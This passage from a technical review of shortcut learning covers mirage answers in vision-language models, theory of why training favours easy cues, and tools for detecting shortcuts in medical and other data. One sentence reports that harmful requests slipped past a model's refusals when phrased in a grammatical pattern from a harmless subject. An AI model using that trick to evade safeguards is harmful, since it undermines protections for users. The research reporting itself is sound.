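Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their headline figures come from models that had no image, so they do not show that the same models ignore images when they have them. Their filtered benchmarks give better evidence because they keep only the questions that all three models got wrong from the text. A model that ignored the image would mostly repeat its mistakes. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, the models scored 67% to 73% with images, so they must have been using them. On the filtered MicroVQA, they scored 15% to 23%, about what guessing would give, so it is unclear whether they got anything from those images. The remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have wrong answer keys.

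Gu and colleagues replaced the image instead of removing it. In 40 questions, the new image made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it relies on learned pairings of images and answers. But GPT-5 also followed the new image in at least a third of the cases, and probably more. If it had ignored the image, it would have repeated its old answers, and at most 17% of them could have been right for the new images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

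Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, examined the internal activity of two smaller models while the image was present. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A simple classifier that read only this activity could tell mirages from other answers 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect two mechanisms, one in which the model answers from the text and one in which it represents an image that isn't there. The labels are a weak point because a model might reach the same answer twice, once from the text and once from the image.

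### Memorized questions

A model can also answer without the image if its training text included the same question and its answer. This is memorization rather than a shortcut, because it does not help with new questions from the same source.

The text-only X-ray model clearly learned shortcuts, because it succeeded on questions it had not seen, and its base model came out about nine months before the benchmark. For the large commercial models, shortcuts are hard to separate from memorized questions, since most of the benchmarks are public. Mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name could have helped the model recall particular questions or the general habits of the people who wrote them.

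In one test, Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level expected from guessing. (With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.) If GPT-5 had remembered which answer was right, it could still have picked it. It seems to have relied on how the original options related to each other, although it could have memorized that as well.

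Memorization and artifacts also need different remedies. Keeping a test private prevents memorization but leaves any artifacts in place. The X-ray model also did well on a private set of questions. B-Clean removes questions that can be answered from memory or from artifacts, but it doesn't show which of the two applied to each question.

### Detecting mirages and training them away

Later work tried to stop models from answering when the image is missing or wrong. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired questions with the right image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, or a blank one. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid, so a model that answered everything would have a mirage rate of 75%. The rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%, so each model answered at least 76%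 of the questions it should have declined.

Their detector uses a separate network to compare the question with small patches of the image. When the two belong together, the match tends to grow stronger in the network's later layers. Without training on labelled examples, the detector cut the mirage rate to 7.5% of invalid inputs. It correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated or blank.

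Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, changed the model itself. They trace mirages to the training objective. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Then

loss of the best model that ignores images − loss of the best model = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, ignoring the image raises the loss by one bit per question if the text leaves both answers equally likely, but by only 0.29 bits if the text makes one answer 95% likely. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so minimizing the loss does not train a model to decline to answer in those cases.

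Their method first trains the model to match each question with its own image. It then shows every question four times, with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trains the model to decline to answer unless the image is the right one. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid inputs that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as a different chest X-ray.

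The trained models also refused some questions they should have answered. Across four runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, the share of valid images it rejected ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

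## Why training settles on the easier cue, and whether scale changes that

In many of the datasets described so far, a model could have got every answer right without a shortcut. A bird's body shows what kind of bird it is in every photograph, even when the background is wrong. If a model relies on the background anyway, that may be because the data made the background predictive, or because the learner is biased toward it over a better cue. An example small enough to work by hand shows how the two interact.

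### A worked example

Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two inputs, a core feature and a cue. The core feature always equals the label. The cue is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples. The cue is larger to represent a feature that fills more of the input, as the background fills more of a photograph than the bird does.

The model is logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the two products to get a score, and answers with the sign of the score. An example's margin is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a right answer. Training lowers the average of

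loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each example pulls on a weight by label × input × doubt, where doubt is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer.

Both weights start at zero, so the doubt is ½ for every example. With a step size of 1, the first step moves the weights by these amounts:

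- Core feature: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- Cue: ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

A conflicting example with the label +1 now scores 0.5 × 1 − 1.35 × 3 = −3.55, so the model misclassifies it, and it misclassifies every other conflicting example too, because the cue is so large. If the cue had been +1 or −1, its weight would have moved by only 0.45, and the model would have classified the conflicting examples correctly from the first step.

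Longer training corrects the mistake. After the first step, the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 1% on aligned examples and 97% on conflicting ones. Although conflicting examples are only 5% of the data, they now account for about five sixths of the gradient on the core feature's weight, and they push the cue's weight down.

| Steps | Core weight | Cue weight | Margin of conflicting examples |
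|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | −3.55 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | about 6 | 0.49 | about 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | about 13 | 0.49 | about 11.5 |

The model classifies the conflicting examples correctly at step 23, but the cue's relative influence fades very slowly. Its weight settles near 0.49, while the core weight grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps the cue still contributes about a quarter as much to the score as the core feature does, and after a million steps about a ninth.

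If the cue is right in every training example, nothing in training corrects the model's reliance on it. Every step moves the weights on the core feature and the cue in the ratio 1 to 3, however long training lasts. The model heads towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Those weights are 0.1 for the core feature and 0.3 for the cue, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. Using the core feature alone would take a weight of 1, which gives a larger sum of squares. When the cue reverses, the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model's answer is wrong.

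### Statistical and geometric skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study a dataset of the same form. As long as some conflicting examples exist, the maximum-margin solution gives the cue no weight, and gradient descent eventually approaches that solution. A well-trained model should therefore ignore the cue, but real models often don't, and the paper identifies two reasons why.

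The slow correction in the table is caused by statistical skew, the imbalance between the numbers of aligned and conflicting examples. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the agreement rate is higher. To test this on neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images, one with an aligned cue and one with a conflicting cue, then duplicated the aligned copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

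A geometric skew arises because large groups contain more hard cases than small ones. Suppose the cue is now +1 or −1, so its size gives it no advantage. The core feature is usually ±1, but in a few of the many aligned examples, the hard cases, it is only ±0.2. The conflicting examples are too few to include any hard cases. Giving every example a margin of at least 1 with the core feature alone takes a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. A weight of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the cue also works, and the sum of squares is 3.2 instead of 25. The maximum-margin solution minimizes that sum, so it uses the cue however long training runs. If a hard case with a conflicting cue appears later, its margin is 0.33 − 0.67, which is negative, so the model gets it wrong.

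Nagarajan and colleagues found the conditions for this skew in handwritten digits and small photographs, where the weights needed to separate the training examples grew with the number of examples. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples, using only core features. For a cue of ±1, they prove that

cue weight ≥ 1 − 2√r

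If r is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the cue reduces the margin by at least 1.2. They also prove that linear models don't rely on the cue in such tasks when both skews are absent. So these models rely on the cue only when the data has at least one of the skews, and a skew does harm only because of how gradient descent responds to it.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can learn much more complicated boundaries than linear models, which can draw only straight ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks learn such boundaries when a simple feature is also available. The paper calls a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces is enough to classify by it. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find rules that use simple features.

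In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy. Scrambling which digit went with which label reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs had no effect. The networks relied on the digits even though a network could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

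In another experiment, the inputs were lists of numbers with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The network used only the simple one. Networks still relied on the simple feature when it could give at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature remained a perfect predictor. Including the simple feature lowered accuracy from 100% to about 95%, even on test data from the same source as the training data.

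Shah and colleagues built these datasets to have a wide gap in difficulty between features, so the results show how extreme the bias can be more than how strong it usually is. The results fit the breast scans described earlier, where scanner field strength and menopause both matched the label perfectly in training, but field strength misled the networks badly and menopause only slightly.

### Gradient starvation

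One proposed mechanism for the bias is gradient starvation. Once a model uses one feature to classify an example confidently, that example's gradient is nearly zero, so it barely changes the weights of the other features either. In the worked example, an aligned example's gradient for the core feature's weight fell by a factor of about 48 in a single step.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of unequal strength. They prove that, in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one.

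In one experiment, a network was trained to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow gap, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, a different architecture and the usual methods against overfitting did not change this.

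Their experiment with coloured digits is more realistic but harder to interpret. The network had to tell digits below five from the rest. Colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Adding a penalty on large scores, designed to prevent starvation, raised test accuracy to 68.4%.

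But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that read every digit perfectly could match only 75% of the labels, and colour was the better predictor in training. A learner with no bias towards simplicity would also have used colour. Much of the fault in this case therefore lies with the data. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test conditions, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

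Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book will probably learn to follow the arrows. They consider this harmful only because, once the arrows explain every move, nothing in training pushes the network to learn chess, although the book contains the information. They add that this effect, which they call gradient starvation, can be useful when the stronger feature keeps working, because ignoring weaker features prevents some overfitting.

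### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two ways a feature can be "strong". Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built datasets with a core feature that was 90% reliable and a second feature that was equally or less reliable but larger. They compared how much each model used the two features with how much the statistically best classifier would, because some use of the second feature is justified when it adds information.

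Networks relied on the larger feature more than the best classifier did, sometimes even when that feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it, which seems to contradict the worked example. This is probably because neither feature predicted the label perfectly in these datasets. A linear model then has a single best set of weights, and if a feature is ten times as large, the model can give it a tenth of the weight. In the worked example, size mattered early in training and when the cue never failed.

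The same pattern appeared in images. A ResNet-18 trained to classify pictures of a circle and a square by their colours favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less reliable. Another test used Waterbirds, which combines photographs of land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. The bird type matched the label 99% of the time, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the two cues conflicted fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking away the background's colour all raised accuracy on those images.

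A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability directly and found that it rose with the correlation.

### Blaming the loss function

Long training, which corrects the model in the worked example, can fail when the data contain noise, even if some training examples contradict the cue. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a linear model trained on 1,000 examples. Each example had a core feature of ±1 that was always right, a cue of ±10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on a test in which the cue was right only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data,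 it still scored below 50%.

On new data, the model got about 90% of aligned examples right and about 30% of conflicting ones. It had used the cue to classify the aligned training examples and had memorised the roughly 100 conflicting ones from accidental patterns in their noise. Once it had memorised them, its predictions for them were no longer uncertain, so training on them no longer corrected the cue's weight. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so excess capacity cannot explain the result. Simplicity in Shah's sense can't either, because the core feature and the cue are equally simple.

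Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for the cue to the loss function, which keeps rewarding larger margins and so leads to the maximum-margin solution. They prove that this solution relies more on the cue than on the core feature when the cue is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. A rule based only on the core feature gives every example the same margin, while a rule that uses the cue gives larger margins to examples where the cue agrees with the label than to those where it conflicts. A loss that stops rewarding larger margins beyond some point should therefore weaken the preference for the cue.

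They tried four such losses on Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handles worst. Ordinary training reached 70.8%, and the new losses reached 75.9% to 80.5%. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but the remaining errors suggest the loss function is only part of the cause.

### What recent theory adds

Most proofs so far concern linear models or heavily simplified networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network under its usual training procedure. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, so neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is a cue that agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples, and the remaining values are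 noise.

The network provably learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. The resulting large margins on aligned examples then suppress learning about the first two values. If conflicting examples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even after enough training to learn the intended rule if the cue were absent.

Conflicting examples can still rescue the network when they are less rare. In simulations with a larger λ, it began to learn the intended rule after about 500 steps. It did not forget the cue, and separate groups of units came to handle the cue and the rule. For a simplified version with a single unit, the intended feature grows at the rate

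R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives about 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so the network takes roughly three times as long to stop relying on the shortcut in the 1% case.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models parts of a network as competing strategies. It finds that training favours core features when each step is computed from a small random batch, and shortcuts when each step is computed from the whole dataset. LaBonte and Muthukumar also used random batches, but their network learned the shortcut. The results may be compatible, because the game-theoretic result concerns which strategies survive in the long run, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's covers a limited number of steps.

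*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under one model of the data, very wide networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks trained on skewed and clean data. It found that shallow layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the cue, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

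### Does scale dissolve shortcuts?

Larger models trained on broader data might escape these problems, because a cue that never fails in a small collection will often fail in a large one. The best-known evidence is CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million images with captions. One version, which was not trained on ImageNet, matched the 76.2% accuracy of a standard ResNet-101 on that dataset. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%. Models trained on captions also tend to rely more on shape, as the tests of texture and shape showed.

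In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues investigated why CLIP was more robust by varying one factor in its training at a time. The variety of the training images explained most of the gain in robustness. The amount of data, the captions and the training objective added little.

In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues found that pretrained language models did better than models without pretraining on tests such as HANS because they learned more from the few examples in the task's training data that contradicted the shortcut. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as the others.

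Both findings agree with the worked example, in which conflicting examples correct the cue's weight. They also suggest that scale should not help when a cue stays linked to the label across even an enormous collection, or when the cue is introduced by the new task after pretraining.

#### Cues that survive in large collections

Qizhou Wang and colleagues looked for cues of the first kind in 2024. They sorted photographs of animals by background and picked pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly. For polar bears, accuracy was about 98% on snow and 71% on grass. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while models trained on ImageNet lost much less. That comparison favours the ImageNet models, because the researchers chose the backgrounds based on CLIP's mistakes. Earlier tests had often favoured CLIP because their makers had built them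 around the mistakes of ImageNet models. Larger models and cleaner training data reduced the losses.

Some cues in large image collections are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. These traces are linked to what the images show. In a web collection of captioned images, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

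To test whether links between image categories and processing traces cause models to use the traces, researchers recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each category one combination and varied how often its images received it. As the link grew stronger, the trained networks became more sensitive to processing. With strong links, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training set. The networks also became better at detecting traces the researchers had not manipulated, such as those left by different makes of camera.

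Stojnić and colleagues then drew three sets of 6.4 million images from the web collection, with weak, natural and strong links between camera settings and caption topics, and trained networks on each using CLIP's objective. The stronger the link, the more the camera settings interfered with recognising content. Since the sets were the same size, the difference came from the strength of the link. A bigger collection with the same links would not necessarily reduce the interference.

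Language models can pick up similar cues from grammar. Chantal Shaib and colleagues reported in 2025 that models may tie sentence structure to subject matter. If questions about geography share a grammatical pattern in training, a model may give a geographical answer to a nonsensical question with the same pattern. The effect appeared in controlled training of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The team also found signs of it in GPT-4o, and showed that a harmful request could get past a model's refusals if it was phrased in a pattern from a harmless subject. Newer models may be less affected.

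#### Cues that arrive with the task

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tested the second possibility, using sounds such as coughing mixed with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. A model received a few labelled clips of each sound and had to classify new ones. In one condition, the new clips of each sound had the same background as its labelled clips. In the other, the backgrounds changed and overlapped between classes. The large encoders, which turn a clip into a list of numbers, stayed fixed, and only a simple classifier on top used the labelled clips.

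The table gives accuracy with five labelled clips per class. The prototype method averages the labelled clips of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The cosine method compares only the direction of the encoder's output. Proto-LP also uses similarities among the unlabelled test clips.

| Encoder | Classifier | Same backgrounds | Changed backgrounds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
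| Small network | Prototypes | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 |
| CLAP | Prototypes | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio (7 billion parameters) | Prototypes | 94.7% | 85.0% | 9.7 |
| CLAP | Cosine | 95.3% | 86.6% | 8.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Cosine | 94.9% | 84.5% | 10.4 |
| CLAP | Proto-LP | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Proto-LP | 98.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 |

With prototypes, the large encoders were much more accurate than the small network in both conditions, but their accuracy fell by nearly as many points when the backgrounds changed. CLAP's error rate almost tripled, from 4.7% to 13.0%. Pretraining had made the encoders good at distinguishing sounds, but it gave the classifier no information about which parts of five noisy clips belonged to the class.

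Changing the classifier helped more than changing the encoder. Abu Ayoub and colleagues' explanation is that a new background mostly changes the length of the encoder's output, so methods that ignore length should be safe. The cosine results count against this, because the cosine method ignores length but lost slightly more points than prototypes did with both large encoders in the table. Proto-LP may lose fewer points because it uses the unlabelled test clips, but BPA also uses them and lost 9 to 12 points with the large encoders.

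## How shortcuts are found before they fail

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far because a model did badly on new data or because they already suspected a particular cue. A hospital choosing a model would like to know in advance whether it relies on a cue nobody has suspected. Researchers have looked for such cues in the training data, in explanations of single decisions and in networks' internal activity. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

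### Screening the dataset

A model can use a cue as a shortcut only if the cue predicts the label and the model can detect it. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures both before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It covers every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls the two measures utility and detectability.

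Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The tool rescales this so that 0 means a match no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. If half the birds in a collection are waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs of waterbirds and 95% of the photographs of other birds, the background has a utility of about 0.71. A similar cue that is right 63% of the time has a utility of only 0.05.

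To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from the input, then calculate how much its predictions on held-out examples reveal about the true values. If older patients' tumours are more often malignant, a network might guess a patient's age partly from the tumour. To prevent this, they train separate networks on malignant and benign images when the disease affects the image's appearance.

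That precaution can backfire when the label depends on the input instead. Suppose injuries and a disease are unrelated, but each can cause death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at patients with the same outcome makes the two predict each other. In such cases, the researchers train one network on all the data.

#### Skin images

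They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores describe the image file, not the patient. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original height and width from other traces. Drenkow and colleagues think these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

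ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection that combined images from a clinic for high-risk patients and a general dermatology practice. The two clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. An audit of this kind can point to a difference between clinics, but a person has to look at the images to find the ruler because rulers were not among the attributes in the table.

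To estimate how much damage a utility of 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial marker that a network could always detect, and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested the trained models on images in which the marker always predicted the wrong label. When the marker's utility matched those of the real attributes, the worst-case loss of AUC was about 0.2. In practice, the camera used would hardly ever predict the wrong label for every patient, so the likely loss is smaller.

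#### Medical notes and intensive care

The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records. The task was to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, for example by casting doubt on the patient's word. In two of three versions of the task, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

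In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the data, such as an absent temperature reading. Hospitals order different tests, so a gap can indicate where a patient was treated.

#### What an audit leaves out

In tests involving hundreds of trained models, an earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably flagged artifacts that people could barely see. An audit can detect such cues only if someone has recorded them as attributes.

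G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that combine several. In the dataset of code words described earlier, each word alone has a utility of zero, but two together reveal the answer. A high score also does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut. If the collection had recorded how irregular each lesion's border was, that attribute might well have scored high on both measures, but doctors would want a model to use it. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts must judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut.

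### Relevance maps and the horse tag

An audit does not show which attributes a particular model uses. Relevance maps try to show this by dividing a model's score among the parts of the input. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance R to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] × Rₖ

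Here aⱼ is the activity of unit j, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. In a single-layer model, an input's relevance is the input times its weight. After 23 steps of training, the small model in the worked example gave the core feature a weight of 1.87 and the cue a weight of 0.61. On an aligned example with the label +1, the core feature contributes 1.87 to the score and the cue contributes 3 × 0.61 = 1.83. The model classifies every training example correctly by then, but dividing the score this way shows that it still relies on the cue for about half of its confidence.

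The best-known shortcut found this way was in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported that for many horse pictures, the relevance lay on a line of text in the corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag.

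The researchers checked the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier called the car a horse. Changing a cue in this way shows whether the classifier relies on it, which a map can only suggest.

Checking thousands of maps by hand is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. They shrank the maps to a common size, grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and inspected a few from each group. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on fences and other surroundings. In the other two, it lay on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The researchers didn't need to suspect the tag beforehand. But it helped that the tag always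 appeared in about the same place, which made the maps alike, and that anyone who saw it would know it had nothing to do with horses.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations work as well when the cue is harder to spot. They planted cues in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and then examined three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for how much a named concept affects the output, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a decision.

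A user who does not suspect a cue has no reason to pick out images that contain it, and will mostly look at explanations for ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared explanations for ordinary images from a model trained with a planted cue and a model trained without it. If the two sets look alike, the user gets no warning.

All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not already know what the cue was. They did especially badly when the cue was a blurred background, which has no location for a map to highlight. The maps also sometimes indicated that the model relied on a cue it did not use.

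*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how widely this result applies. It examines whether a computer, if not a person, can tell the explanations of a model with a shortcut from those of a clean model. A computer often can, but people often cannot see the differences, so the usual method of showing users a picture fails to convey them. Using these differences in practice would also require a clean model for comparison, which someone whose model has an unknown shortcut generally doesn't have.

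#### Noise in diffraction images

Physicists are better placed to find shortcuts because they often know where in an image the evidence should be. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published an example in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. They trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction images. One had first been trained on ordinary photographs, and the other on both photographs and simulated diffraction images. Both were then trained on the same 250 experimental images.

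Two networks were similarly accurate on conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that one relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, the pattern that the crystal structure produces.

However, a heatmap that highlights an odd place is not always evidence of a shortcut. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that distinguishes two nickel compounds by their diffraction patterns. Its heatmaps highlighted regions that looked empty instead of the bright diffraction spots. When the researchers shifted the pattern for one of the compounds, the highlighted area moved with it. That area seems to correspond to a gap between two zones of spots. A gap can be good evidence for one compound if the other would produce a spot there. Only someone who knows the physics can judge whether a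 heatmap shows this kind of evidence or a shortcut.

#### Models trained without labels

The same tools work on models trained without labels, since relevance can be traced back from any score, such as a measure of how unusual an image is. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared relevance maps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of the real defects in images. Every model relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases, and the models differed in how they did so. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extends the finding to other kinds of unsupervised model and reports that such shortcuts are widespread.

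Finding shortcuts early matters more for unsupervised models than for ordinary classifiers, because many other systems use the output of unsupervised models as their input. A detector built for one hospital may inherit a reliance on a cue that never appeared in its designers' own data.

### Reading the network's internal features

A concept probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some property from a network's internal activity. Drenkow and colleagues used probes to check their audit. They froze networks trained to recognise malignant lesions and replaced the last layer with a new one trained to predict an attribute. Although the original networks had not been trained to predict the year of collection, the probe for it reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses.

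This shows that the networks encoded the year, but they may not have used it for the diagnosis. A probe also needs examples labelled with the concept, so it can only test for a shortcut that someone already suspects.

Sparse autoencoders try to list a network's concepts without being told what to look for. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites the activity x of a layer as a sum of a few directions taken from a large dictionary:

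x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature, b is a constant, and ε is the part the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Training keeps ε small and most of the strengths at zero. People then read the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what the feature represents.

#### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The data therefore contained no conflicting examples. Their method, called SHIFT, has three steps:

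1. Find the internal features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person examine each one and decide whether it has anything to do with the task.
3. Switch off those that do not, such as features that respond to "she" and "her".

On biographies balanced across gender and profession, the original classifier was right about 62% of the time. SHIFT raised this to about 88%, and retraining the final layer with the features still switched off raised it to about 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The method used no balanced data. Instead of examples in which gender and profession conflict, which the training data lacked, it relied on a person's knowledge that pronouns do not determine profession.

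The test was favourable because gender is a concept that people recognise at once. Autoencoders also miss some information. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the method of Marks and colleagues to a similar classifier, and its diagrams include error terms that affect the output but that no feature captures. A person judging the features would never see a shortcut that runs through these error terms.

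*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that disappointing results with sparse autoencoders mostly come from using them to act on concepts researchers could already name. It considers them more promising for finding concepts nobody has listed, including spurious correlations in existing models.

#### Planted links in a collection of texts

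*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this use on data. The researchers hid small sets of unusual texts, such as Croatian ones with emoticons, in a collection of 10,000, where they made up between 0.1% and 1% of the total. They then searched for pairs of features that differ in meaning but nearly always occur together. Their measure of co-occurrence, for features a and b, is

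NPMI = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

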